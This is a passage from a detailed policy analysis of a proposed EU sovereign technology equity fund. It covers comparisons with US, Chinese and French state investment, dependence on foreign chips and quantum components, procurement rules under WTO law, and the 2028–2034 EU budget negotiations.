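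The Centre also suggests linking part of the manager's pay to selling companies within the EU. Private managers usually keep about a fifth of the profits. Suppose the fund paid €100 million for a stake that an American buyer would take for €300 million and a European one for €260 million. At that rate, the manager would earn €40 million from the American sale and €32 million from the European one. If the contract cut the manager's share to 16 per cent for sales outside the EU, the manager would earn €32 million either way. But the fund's investors would still lose €40 million by choosing the European buyer, and any pension fund among them would have a duty to its members to object. The public investors could compensate the others, which would at least make the cost of keeping the company European visible.

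If steering private money towards strategic technology does not work, the Centre would consider giving the European Investment Bank a larger mandate to buy stakes directly. That would restore some of the public control the Commission has just given away.

### The American government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, about 17 per cent below the market price that day. The money came from grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, so Intel received no additional money. The government also gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in profits from the projects they supported.

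The US government is formally a passive shareholder, with no board seat and an agreement to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from selling them. But the government hardly needs a board seat to put pressure on the company, since President Trump had publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign two weeks before the deal.

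The investment quickly made money. SoftBank and Nvidia also agreed to buy Intel shares, at about $23 each, and by the end of 2025 the price was near $37. The government's stake, which cost $8.9 billion, was then worth about $16 billion. Part of the gain came from the discount, and investors may also have expected the government to protect a company it partly owned. The gain is not evidence that the stake increased chip production. Intel warned that having the government as a shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which made up about three-quarters of its revenue.

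The US government is now taking the same approach to quantum computing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give about $2 billion to nine companies, half of it to IBM, in return for minority stakes. The letters are preliminary, and it is much too early to judge the results. The US stakes would come with industrial grants, whereas the EU's fund would have to persuade private investors that each share purchase is worth making on its own.

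### China's chip and venture funds

China has the longest record with a fund of this size. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, roughly €85 billion in all. The finance ministry, state banks and other mostly state-owned investors supplied the money. The fund takes minority stakes. Its first round had a planned life of 15 years, with about five years each for investing, holding and selling.

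China's Big Fund helped build important companies. The memory-chip maker YMTC became a serious competitor, and in 2023 the chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced processors for Huawei despite American export controls. There was also waste and alleged corruption. Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate whose subsidiaries had received the fund's money, defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the fund's president. China may consider the losses worth it, because it wanted a domestic chip industry more than a financial return. European pension funds could not accept losses on their members' savings for that reason.

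Chinese officials can also be personally accused of squandering state assets if an investment loses money. Many state investors therefore demanded redemption clauses, which oblige a company or its founder to buy back the shares if, for example, it fails to list on an exchange by a certain date. These clauses make equity work much like a loan and lead founders to avoid the risks the money was meant to fund. In January 2025 China's cabinet told government funds to tolerate failures and judge results across the whole portfolio. A national venture fund launched in December 2025 has a 20-year life and 100 billion yuan from the central government. It must put most of its money into very young companies, with no more than 50 million yuan (about €6 million) in each investment.

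### France and Bpifrance

Bpifrance, a public investment bank owned by the French state and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts, is closer to what the Commission has in mind. It normally takes minority stakes alongside private investors. In 2013 it set up a €500 million fund, Large Venture, for French companies that had outgrown small venture funds. The EU now wants to fill a similar gap across Europe. Bpifrance has backed Mistral and the quantum company Alice & Bob. It also backed Ÿnsect, which bred insects for animal feed and raised about $600 million from public and private sources before a court put it into liquidation in December 2025. These few cases cannot show whether Bpifrance chooses better than private investors, but Ÿnsect shows that investing alongside them does not always prevent expensive mistakes.

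Bpifrance also manages France's share of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, in which France and Italy together hold 27.5 per cent. In April 2025 its supervisory board rejected an Italian government nominee, and Italy's economy minister then withdrew support for the chief executive, whom the board continued to back. If two governments can quarrel over one company, 27 governments with direct votes in dozens of companies would quarrel regularly. This is a good reason to give the EU fund a single independent manager, even if that manager sometimes chooses companies like ICEYE.

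### Studies of public, private and mixed investors

In *Government, Venture Capital and the Growth of European High-Tech Entrepreneurial Firms* (2014), Luca Grilli and Samuele Murtinu compared how young European technology companies grew after receiving money from different kinds of investors. Companies backed by private venture funds increased their sales faster. Money from government-managed funds alone had a negligible effect. When both kinds of funds invested together, sales grew faster only if the private investor led.

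Cumming, Grilli and Murtinu found in *Governmental and Independent Venture Capital Investments in Europe* (2017) that companies with both public and private investors were more likely to exit, by listing on an exchange or being bought, than companies with private investors alone. Companies with only public investors did worse. Brander, Du and Hellmann also found more successful exits among companies with mixed funding, and attribute most of this to the larger sums those companies raised.

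These results support the model used for the Scaleup Europe Fund, although it is somewhat unclear how to classify that fund. It leads rounds with public money, which did not help in Grilli and Murtinu's data, but it leaves decisions to a private firm, which did help. If the Commission both ran the new fund itself and led rounds, it would be using the model with the worst record.

China is a partial exception. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng and colleagues found that the AI companies backed by Chinese government funds looked weaker at the start than those chosen by private funds, but then grew faster. Weaker companies have more room to grow, and local governments can also become their customers, so the faster growth may have little to do with how well the government funds chose.

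Selection is a problem for all these studies, because a public fund can have a lower success rate than a private one and still have helped its companies more. Suppose 40 per cent of a public fund's companies succeed, compared with 60 per cent of a private fund's. If the public fund backed companies that private investors had rejected, and only 30 per cent of them would have succeeded without it, it added ten percentage points. The private fund may have added nothing if its successful companies would have succeeded anyway. Researchers try to correct for this by matching similar companies, but they cannot observe everything investors learned from meeting them.

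Databases also tend to omit companies that failed early, which makes investors who back many weak companies look more successful than they are. Grilli and Murtinu checked for this, but not every study can. Short study periods can also mislead. A study that valued ICEYE in December 2025 and June 2026 would have found that its investors had quadrupled their money, although most had not sold their shares. It may take 15 years to learn what a stake in a chip or quantum company was worth. Most of this research also measures sales growth and exits rather than sovereignty, so a sale to an American buyer counts as a success even though it is a failure by the Commission's standards.

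### Buying at the prices of 2026

Good companies can be bad investments if the price is too high. ICEYE's valuation was about 40 times its 2025 sales. If investors will pay only eight times sales in ten years, when the company is mature, its sales must grow fivefold to keep the same valuation. To earn its new shareholders 15 per cent a year, it would need about €5 billion in sales, 20 times as much as in 2025. That requires growth of 35 per cent a year for a decade, and more if the company issues new shares.

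The same calculation applies to AI companies. At Mistral's September 2026 valuation of €21 billion, a €500 million investment would buy about 2.4 per cent of the company. To return 15 per cent a year for ten years, Mistral would have to be worth €85 billion by the end. This is possible, given what investors have paid for American AI companies, but only if Mistral has few setbacks.

Large investors often receive preferred shares, which give them some protection by entitling them to get their money back before founders and employees do. If the fund paid €500 million for 5 per cent of a €10 billion company that was later sold for €4 billion, ordinary shares would bring in €200 million, but preferred shares could return the full €500 million. This protection normally ends when a company lists on a stock exchange, because preferred shares then convert into ordinary ones. It also does not cover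 existing shares bought from employees or founders, unless the buyer negotiates it.

Nobody knows what shares in technology companies will cost in 2028. After the dot-com peak in March 2000, the Nasdaq index fell by 78 per cent in two and a half years and took until 2015 to recover. The fund could limit its losses from a similar fall by investing slowly. If it spread €30 billion evenly over seven years and valuations halved after the second, the €8.6 billion already invested would lose €4.3 billion on paper, but the remaining €21.4 billion would buy twice as many shares per euro. If it had instead invested €20 billion in the first two years, it would have lost €10 billion on paper and have only a third of its money left to invest. The manager therefore needs permission to invest little in some years, even though ministers will want to announce results.

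The fund could also add most in a slump, when good companies would struggle to find other investors and their shares would be cheap. But a fund that may invest only when a private investor sets the price would then have few rounds to join. The partners could let it lead rounds alone during a slump, using an independent valuation. They would have to agree on this beforehand, because once the slump began, losses on earlier investments would make governments reluctant to let the manager buy more.

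## Whether European ownership would reduce dependence on the US and China

The fund could buy good companies at fair prices and still leave Europe almost as dependent on the United States and China as before. A European shareholder has a say in who buys a company and where it keeps its head office, but the company will go on buying foreign chips if nobody in Europe makes them.

### Owners, suppliers, customers and foreign law

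A foreign owner can close a factory, move patents abroad or obey orders from its own government. A European stake directly reduces this kind of dependence if it carries enough votes.

European ownership does much less to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let companies in ten EU countries buy advanced American AI chips freely but capped sales to the other 17. The big American cloud companies could have applied for general permission to build data centres in those 17 countries. A Polish-owned data centre in Warsaw might therefore have found it harder to get chips than an American-owned one in the same city. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

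A company can also depend too heavily on a few customers. DigitalEurope warned that Europe has few large companies working on quantum computing, which leaves start-ups more reliant on public money and public orders. Some look for customers in America instead. In 2025, for example, IQM sold a quantum computer to the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The fund could pay for a bigger sales team in Europe, but it could not make European companies need quantum computers.

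A company can be subject to foreign law because of its components and foreign offices as well as its owners. ASML is Dutch, but the light source in its most advanced machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego, and American pressure helped persuade the Dutch government not to let ASML sell those machines to China. In 2025 a court in Ontario ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to give Canadian police data from servers in France, Britain and Australia, although French law forbids handing over such data outside official channels.

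Ownership affects how easily American authorities can obtain European data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's approval. It would be much harder for an American court to compel a European provider with no business in the United States to hand over data.

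### What an AI company buys from abroad

Mistral is a good test case because the EU's existing fund already owns part of it. The company needs chips, data centres to house them, and cloud services to reach many of its customers.

Chips are the hardest to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, and their memory comes mainly from South Korea. The EU had 9.8 per cent of the world chip market in 2022, according to the European Court of Auditors, and no European company makes the most advanced chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that a very large AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. By that estimate, if the fund put €1 billion into a European data centre, roughly €600 million would go to an American supplier.

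Buying a stake in a European chip designer would help only partly, because designers such as France's SiPearl also rely on TSMC's factories. If a war stopped shipments from Taiwan, the location of production would matter more than its ownership. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden to make older types of chips for cars and industry. It owns 70 per cent of the plant, and three European companies share the rest. In such a war, this plant would help German carmakers more than a European-owned designer with no factory would.

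Some cut-offs would also hurt sooner than others. An American cloud company can suspend a customer's account within a day. If the US government stopped chip exports, the chips already in European data centres would keep working for years, and their owners would fall behind gradually. In 2025 Mistral announced plans for its own computing centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips. That would replace some dependence on American clouds with dependence on American chips, which is an improvement because it would give Europe more time to respond. The fund could pay for more such centres.

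The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked and China 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries, including those in Europe. American companies also dominate the EU's cloud market.

European ownership makes the most difference for AI models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. With so few developers, Europe would lose much of its capacity to develop them if Mistral sold itself to an American group. European companies can also protect themselves by running open-weight models on their own computers, where foreign developers can't switch them off, but they would still rely on those developers for better versions.

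### What a quantum computer maker buys from abroad

Europe is stronger in quantum hardware than in AI, but even its best suppliers rely on parts and materials from elsewhere.

| Part | Europe's position | Where it relies on others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigerators | Finland's Bluefors leads the market | Coolers from New York State and Japan |
| Lasers | Germany's Toptica and Menlo Systems are among the leaders | Some laser diodes from Japan |
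| Control electronics | Qblox in the Netherlands is a strong supplier | Programmable chips from the American companies AMD and Altera |
| Rare isotopes | Urenco enriches some isotopes in the Netherlands | Helium-3 from the United States and Russia, and purified silicon from Russia |
| Quantum chips | IQM makes its own in Finland, and research centres have production lines | Some manufacturing equipment from the United States and Japan |

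No manufacturer needs everything in the table. IQM's superconducting computers need refrigerators and helium-3, while Pasqal's machines, which hold single atoms in place with laser light, need good lasers instead. Quantum chips don't need the tiny features of the latest AI chips, so a start-up or a research centre can make them.

A European company can own a key supplier and still depend on US export rules, as Bluefors does. The Finnish company's refrigerators use a device called a pulse tube to cool first to a few degrees above absolute zero. In 2023 Bluefors bought Cryomech, a leading maker of pulse tubes, but Cryomech's factory is in Syracuse, New York. Since September 2024 the United States has required licences to export quantum computers and some of their parts, including powerful pulse tubes. It exempts countries with similar controls of their own, but could withdraw the exemption.

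A shortage of helium-3 would affect new machines more than existing ones, because a refrigerator circulates the same gas for years. In 2025 Bluefors agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year from Interlune, an American start-up that hopes to mine it on the Moon. Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant could be a less speculative source. It produces tritium, about 5.5 per cent of which decays into helium-3 each year, and the plant's operator is building a facility to extract the tritium under a contract worth about €200 million. If the operator also collected the helium-3, Europe would gain its own supply for much less than the cost of one of the fund's planned investments. This would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign helium-3 more surely than another stake in a company that buys the gas.

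### Who would fail the control test

The Quantum Act's purchasing rule is the Commission's most direct attempt to make European ownership matter in purchasing. According to Reuters, as quoted by Chu, the draft justifies the rule by citing the technology's "possible impact" on security, as well as the EU's strategic interests and "technological autonomy".

European subsidiaries of American groups would fail the EU-control test, as would any start-up under American control. Companies with many small foreign shareholders are harder to classify. IQM and Pasqal trade on Nasdaq, so Americans can buy any number of their shares, but thousands of small shareholders do not control a company unless they act together. If the Act defines control as decisive influence, both companies would probably pass, although they would have to check again whenever an investor built up a large stake.

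National governments may be stricter. France excluded Pasqal from a national defence project a month after the company's Nasdaq listing, according to 观察者网's *欧盟耍小心机* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article does not give France's reason, which may have been unrelated to the shareholders. If the listing was the reason, keeping the head office in France and giving the state power to vet buyers was not enough to keep Pasqal in the project.

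Most foreign companies could still bid if they failed the EU-control test. Chu reports that the draft also admits companies from countries that have a reciprocal partnership with the EU or belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. An unnamed senior EU official quoted by 观察者网 said that companies from the agreement's member countries would in principle be treated the same as EU-controlled ones. The milder reading of the rule is therefore much more likely than the strict one.

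| Supplier | EU-controlled? | Could it bid for a contract that the WTO agreement covers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQM or Pasqal | Probably | Yes |
| IBM's Spanish subsidiary | No | Yes, unless the buyer restricts the contract for security reasons |
| A British, Swiss, Japanese or Canadian company | No | Yes, with the same condition |
| A European subsidiary of a Chinese group | No | No |

A Spanish public body could therefore buy another IBM quantum computer without a new agreement between the EU and the United States. The hypothetical Portuguese sensor company could also sell itself to an American group and still bid for most railway contracts, though it might lose its place in a strategic project. The rule is a weak way to reduce dependence on the United States because it would give EU-controlled companies little protection from American rivals and their founders less reason to turn down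 American buyers.

### What the WTO agreement allows

The EU had little choice but to admit American companies. Members of the procurement agreement promise not to treat a local supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. Excluding IBM's Spanish subsidiary because its parent is American would very probably break that promise.

The promise covers only the public bodies and types of purchases that each member lists as open to the others. Members can also buy a prototype without open competition if it was developed under a research contract they commissioned. Since many quantum computers are close to prototypes, public buyers already have a lawful way to favour a local start-up.

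The EU official said that buyers could also restrict individual tenders if they had doubts about security. The WTO agreement has an exception that permits this for purchases indispensable for national security or defence. A navy buying a navigation sensor for submarines would have a much stronger case than a hospital buying a scanner. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that a country must use a similar exception in good faith and that panels can review its use. The draft's other reason, technological autonomy, isn't a ground for exclusion under the agreement.

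China applied to join the agreement in 2007 but is still not a member. Its companies also have little protection under EU law. Sanchez-Graells, in *Bordering the irresponsible*, quotes Commission guidance that bidders from countries without a procurement treaty "do not enjoy any rights deriving from EU public procurement law". The guidance followed two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, one concerning a Chinese train maker.

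Similar rules may soon apply to other public purchases. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's three main procurement directives with a single regulation, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* describes a leaked draft that would have let public buyers favour suppliers from the EU and from countries with procurement treaties. If Parliament and the Council adopted that provision, public buyers could turn away Chinese quantum suppliers even without the Quantum Act.

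### What approval could mean for Britain, Switzerland, Japan and Canada

All four countries belong to the WTO agreement, so their companies could bid for the contracts it covers without a separate partnership. Each country also has its own agreement with the EU. *Public Procurement*, a legal text on the EU–UK trade deal, explains that the deal incorporates the WTO rules and adds further ones.

A special partnership could still matter in areas these agreements don't cover. British or Japanese companies might want to join strategic projects or compete for research contracts. They might also want to supply parts that the Commission reserves for EU-controlled companies, if the final law let approved partners do so. Europe would benefit too, since Japan makes pulse tubes and laser diodes, and Canada extracts tritium from its reactors and can sell the helium-3 it decays into.

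In 2021 the Commission tried to keep British, Swiss and Israeli researchers out of some quantum projects in Horizon Europe, but relaxed the plan after several member states objected. The same dispute could recur when the EU decides which partners to approve under the Quantum Act.

### Objections to the rule, and the reply

The Chinese government had already objected to the wider procurement reform in September, when a commerce ministry spokesperson urged the EU to follow WTO rules and revise clauses that could exclude foreign companies, according to Xinhua's *China urges EU to revise discriminatory clauses in public procurement act proposal* (2026). China has little legal basis for this demand, but it can still retaliate. In June 2025 the EU barred Chinese companies from its larger public contracts for medical devices, and China imposed a similar ban on European companies about two weeks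 later.

The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU was more conciliatory. It told Chu it accepted the need for a European quantum industry and secure supply chains, but warned that exclusion would raise the cost of innovation and split the field into closed blocs. Guo Guoping, a co-founder of the Chinese company Origin Quantum, said Chinese equipment performs well for its price. Guo has an obvious interest, and a lower price does not address security, the Commission's stated reason for the rule.

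American companies have less reason to object to the Quantum Act. The Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry coalition, praised it on launch day for focusing on investment instead of regulation, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The coalition would probably have been less supportive of a rule that excluded American companies.

The objections from Europe's own quantum sector are harder to answer because they concern imported parts. The WTO exception clearly helps foreign companies that bid for contracts, but it is less clear whether it would apply to the Commission's list of restricted components. Even if a single imported part would not disqualify a bid, a start-up that depends on an American control system will want to know whether that system is on the list.

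Defenders of the rule do not promise complete independence. A second EU official told reporters that technological sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency and that countries will depend on one another's technology for a long time, according to 观察者网. This is a sensible answer to the charge of protectionism, but it is also a concession that the Act will leave much of the dependence on America in place. Defenders could add that governments can use the security exception more often if relations with Washington get worse.

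### Blocking stakes and golden shares

If the EU wants to keep the companies it finances European, the fund can negotiate for power over their future, or governments can use the law. Either approach would leave someone worse off.

The simplest tool is a stake large enough to block major decisions. In Germany, a shareholder with more than 25 per cent of the votes can stop a merger or a change to a company's statutes. The state-owned bank KfW paid €450 million for 25.1 per cent of the defence electronics company Hensoldt to gain this power. A stake of that size in a quantum company worth €1 billion would cost about €250 million, but one in Mistral would cost more than €5 billion. With €30 billion to invest, the fund could buy blocking stakes in only about a dozen companies worth €10 billion each. A blocking stake would also not prevent the other shareholders from selling their shares to a foreign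 buyer.

Germany's investment in the vaccine developer CureVac shows the risk of buying a stake to keep a technology at home. In June 2020 the state development bank KfW agreed to pay €300 million for about 23 per cent of the company, after reports that the American government wanted to secure its work. CureVac's first Covid vaccine then failed. In 2025 the German company BioNTech agreed to buy CureVac at a price that valued KfW's remaining stake at roughly half of what it had paid. CureVac remained under German ownership, but its technology was worth much less than the government had hoped.

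A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale, however few shares it owns. It needs almost no public money, but it lowers the price of everyone else's shares. Suppose investors expect to sell a company in a few years. A European buyer would pay €2.5 billion, and there is a 60 per cent chance that an American one would offer €3 billion, so they can expect €2.8 billion on average. If they know the state will veto the American offer, they can expect only €2.5 billion, so they should pay about 11 per cent less for their shares today. To raise €500 million, the founders would then have to sell 20 per cent of the company instead of about 18 per cent.

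Golden shares also carry a legal risk. The Court of Justice has struck down several because they restricted the free movement of capital inside the EU. In 2002 it upheld two Belgian ones, which let a minister oppose specific decisions about the gas network, but only within a short deadline and subject to court review. A veto the fund negotiates as an ordinary investor is probably legally safer than one a government writes into law, but private investors would still offer less.

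### Location conditions and takeover screening

The fund could also make a company promise to keep its head office, laboratories or factory in Europe for a set period, such as ten years, and to buy back the fund's shares if it leaves. This would be a small burden if the company wants to stay anyway, but a much larger one if most of its customers turn out to be American. American venture funds that insist on a Delaware parent company would refuse to invest under such a condition, so the company would have fewer investors to choose from.

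A company required to keep its head office in Europe could keep a small one in Helsinki and hire all its new engineers in Boston. A condition on research spending or staff would be harder to evade, but it would also stop managers from making changes that the business needs. A company close to bankruptcy could not afford to buy the shares back, even if the contract required it.

Governments can screen foreign takeovers of sensitive companies, and forbid them or set conditions, without owning a stake. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed that every member state must screen foreign investments in fields including AI, chips and quantum technology. National governments still decide whether to allow a purchase, so a company's chances of selling to an American buyer may depend on which country it is in.

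When a government blocks a foreign takeover, the company's owners bear most of the cost. In 2020 France stopped the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, a maker of night-vision components, for about €425 million. The French investment firm HLD bought it the following year for about €370 million, 13 per cent less. The company itself did well, and listed in Paris in 2024 as Exosens at a value of about €1 billion. Denmark was less strict with NKT Photonics, whose lasers have uses in quantum technology. It refused a Japanese takeover in 2023 but approved a second application, and the sale was completed in 2024.

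Screening can stop a sale, but it does not fund the company. Photonis was fortunate to find a European buyer. A quantum company with three months of cash left and only an American bidder might close if its government blocked the sale. The fund could keep such a company going by investing quickly. But if governments could count on the fund to step in, they would have less reason to hesitate before blocking a sale, and the fund could end up owning companies that its manager would never have chosen.

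## Whether the EU's long-term budget will supply the public share

The fund's EU money would come from a budget that the member states have not yet agreed on. In the earlier illustration, the EU budget supplied €4.5 billion of the fund's €7.1 billion in public money. That €4.5 billion is only about 0.25 per cent of the smallest total budget now under discussion, but each new draft has cut the spending that could pay for the fund, and many other projects compete for the same money.

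### The Commission's proposal and the budget lines

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, in current prices, which include expected inflation. The same budget is about €1.76 trillion in 2025 prices, which the negotiators mostly use. Press reports often mix the two price bases.

The proposal would create a European Competitiveness Fund, a broad spending programme that could give grants and guarantees as well as buy shares. The €410 billion in the title of Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes €410 billion Competitiveness Fund* appears to include Horizon Europe, for which the Commission proposed €175 billion. That would leave about €235 billion in current prices, or €207 billion in 2025 prices, for the Competitiveness Fund itself.

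The Council of the EU's draft *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (June 2026) breaks these programmes down. None of the budget lines below is reserved for the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, but each could contribute to it.

| Budget line | Amount in the June draft | Possible use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitiveness Fund, digital | €43.6 billion (2025 prices) | Stakes in AI, chip and quantum companies |
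| Competitiveness Fund, security, defence and space | €106.1 billion (2025 prices) | Stakes in companies with military or space products |
| Competitiveness Fund, health, biotechnology and farming | €17.2 billion (2025 prices) | Stakes in biotechnology companies |
| Horizon Europe, innovation | €32.9 billion (2025 prices) | Equity through the European Innovation Council |
| New InvestEU instrument, paid for by the Competitiveness Fund | At least €17 billion (current prices) | Guarantees and equity through public banks |

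Using the InvestEU instrument would cost the EU budget the least. It could guarantee up to €70 billion of investment, with at least half of the minimum guarantee going to the EIB Group. Today's InvestEU sets aside 40 cents for each euro it guarantees. At that rate, a €4.5 billion guarantee would tie up €1.8 billion of EU money, but the EIB Group would itself have to provide the €4.5 billion to buy the shares. The instrument would also receive repayments from older EU investments.

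The budget's digital line is the most obvious source of money. A €4.5 billion contribution would take about a tenth of it, and it would probably also have to help pay for the Quantum Act's hubs, new chip plants and AI computing centres.

### Three rounds of cuts

Cyprus wrote the June draft while holding the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2026. The draft cut the Commission's total by only 2 per cent but largely spared farming and regional development, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency unveils Negotiating Box with figures*. The Competitiveness Fund lost about 4 per cent, according to IDDRI, a French think tank.

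Ireland took over the presidency in July and proposed a smaller budget in October. EU leaders held to their positions at a summit on 15 October, and several rejected the December deadline for a deal, according to Euronews' *Inconclusive sparring at EU summit puts budget timeline into question* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the summits as president of the European Council, then took charge of the talks.

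On 21 November Costa proposed a long-term budget of €1.78 trillion in current prices, €204 billion less than the Commission had proposed. *Bilancio pluriennale, Costa propone 181 miliardi di tagli* (Bonini, 2026) puts the cut at €181 billion, which is almost exactly the same amount expressed in 2025 prices.

The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told the leaders that Costa's draft took "a further 22 billion euro" from the Competitiveness Fund and left it €52.5 billion below the Commission's proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament leader warns bloc risking cohesion with deep budget cuts* (2026). This implies that the Irish draft had already cut about €30.5 billion. In the table, her figures are assumed to be in 2025 prices.

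| Draft | Competitiveness Fund | Cut from the Commission's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, July 2025 | €207 billion | – |
| Cyprus, June 2026 | €199 billion | 4 per cent |
| Ireland, October 2026 | About €177 billion | 15 per cent |
| Costa, November 2026 | About €155 billion | 25 per cent |

If Metsola was using current prices, Costa's cut is about 22 per cent. His draft would still increase competitiveness spending by 120 per cent from the current budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). The governments are arguing over how fast this spending should grow, and any of the drafts could accommodate the fund if governments made it a priority.

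Supplying the public share becomes harder if private investors contribute only three euros for each public one, because the share then rises to €12.5 billion. If governments and the EIB Group still supplied only €2.6 billion, the EU budget would have to provide €9.9 billion. If the digital budget line were cut by a quarter from the level the Commission proposed, it would be worth about €34 billion in 2025 prices, and the fund would take roughly a quarter of it.

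### Who wants what

EU leaders met again on 26 November, the day after the Commission announced the fund, and stopped without a deal early the next morning. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe two main camps in *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden want a smaller budget. A group of 17 countries, including Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, wants to protect farm subsidies and regional funds.

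This split is bad for the fund. Germany and Finland want the EU to put competitiveness and defence first, but they are also among the countries that want a smaller budget. The countries that oppose a smaller budget mostly want the money for farms and regions. If one side gets a smaller total and the other protects farms and regions, competitiveness will take most of the cuts. Costa's draft already cuts the budget heading that covers competitiveness by about 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the budget as a whole.

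Macron is the fund's most prominent supporter and called Costa's cuts a "strategic mistake", but he may not be in office when the leaders reach a deal. France elects a new president in April and May 2027, and Macron has said he could not conclude the talks after the end of 2026. The far-right candidate Marine Le Pen wants to halve France's net contribution to the EU.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has also made his support for the long-term budget conditional on all 27 EU countries helping to finance Ukraine. The Commission wants to lend Ukraine up to €45 billion more in 2027, but the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia have so far sought to stay out of the new loan. The fund's EU money therefore depends partly on the dispute over financing Ukraine.

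The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. Merz has said the meeting could run longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026), while the Italian and Dutch prime ministers say they have no binding deadline. It is normal for the first summit to fail, as it did in November 2012 and February 2020. Leaders then agreed within three months and five months, respectively.

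### What Parliament can do

Even after all 27 governments agree on the budget, more than half of all members of the European Parliament must vote for it. On the day the Commission announced the fund, members warned Costa that they would not approve the budget unless it was bigger, according to Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026).

Parliament wants a long-term budget worth 1.27 per cent of the EU's gross national income, with repayments of the EU's pandemic debt on top. Costa's draft offers 0.97 per cent without those repayments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). The difference is roughly €400 billion over seven years.

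Parliament has settled for much less before. In 2013 it rejected the leaders' deal, then accepted the same total in return for more flexible spending rules. In 2020 it won about €16 billion extra, including €4 billion for Horizon Europe and €1 billion for InvestEU. Parliament has again named competitiveness as a priority, so its negotiators might win back some of the money that could pay for the fund, but they are unlikely to reverse most of the cuts.

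### If there is no budget by the end of 2027

If the EU had no new long-term budget by the end of 2027, its treaties would keep that year's spending limits in force until it adopted one. But the EU also needs a law for each programme, and most of the current laws expire at the end of 2027. Parliament and the Council could extend InvestEU and Horizon Europe for a year, while the Competitiveness Fund would have to wait. The EU could still put a small sum into the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund through the extended programmes, much as the Commission found €1 billion for the Scaleup Europe Fund in the current budget.

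A late deal would also delay the programme laws and the funding. The Council of the EU says leaders need to agree before the end of 2026 so that the programme laws can pass in 2027 and funding can start in January 2028. Last time, 20 months passed between leaders agreeing on the current budget in July 2020 and the European Investment Bank signing its InvestEU guarantee agreement in March 2022. At that pace, a deal in December 2026 would make guarantees available in August 2028. If France's next president took over the talks and leaders agreed in October 2027, guarantees would be available in mid-2029.

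### The European Sovereignty Fund of 2022

In September 2022, von der Leyen promised a similar fund, the European Sovereignty Fund, to ensure that the future of industry was "made in Europe", but she did not name a sum. The United States had just passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered large subsidies for clean technology, and European governments feared that factories would move there.

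What the EU adopted was the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), with much less new money than the Commission had requested.

| Date | Step | New money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | Von der Leyen announces the European Sovereignty Fund | No amount |
| June 2023 | The Commission proposes STEP instead | €10 billion |
| October 2023 | Parliament asks for more | €13 billion |
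| February 2024 | Leaders agree on a revised EU budget | €1.5 billion |

The Commission had wanted to give €3 billion of the €10 billion to InvestEU and €500 million to the European Innovation Council, the two recipients most useful for equity. Neither received any of the new money, because EU leaders put the entire €1.5 billion into the European Defence Fund. The Commission now describes STEP as a way of pooling resources from 11 existing programmes. This makes it easier for a project that wins one EU grant to find other funding, but it falls far short of a sovereignty fund.

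In May 2020 the Commission proposed an even larger scheme, which would have spent €31 billion on supporting equity investment in companies that the pandemic had weakened. The Commission hoped to mobilise €300 billion, but leaders dropped the scheme entirely two months later. New schemes are easy to cut because nobody receives money from them yet, whereas millions of farmers would notice a cut in their subsidies.

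The outcome of STEP may be too pessimistic a guide to this negotiation. The Commission proposed STEP in the middle of a budget period, when any new money required extra contributions or cuts elsewhere, and leaders gave priority to €50 billion for Ukraine. This time the whole budget is under negotiation. But Ukraine is again competing for attention and money, and many of the same governments want to spend less.

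If leaders cut the fund's €4.5 billion by 85 per cent, as they did with STEP, about €700 million would remain. With the €2.6 billion from governments and the EIB Group, the fund would have €3.3 billion of public money. It could reach about €13 billion with three private euros for each public one, or €23 billion with six.

### National governments and the EIB Group

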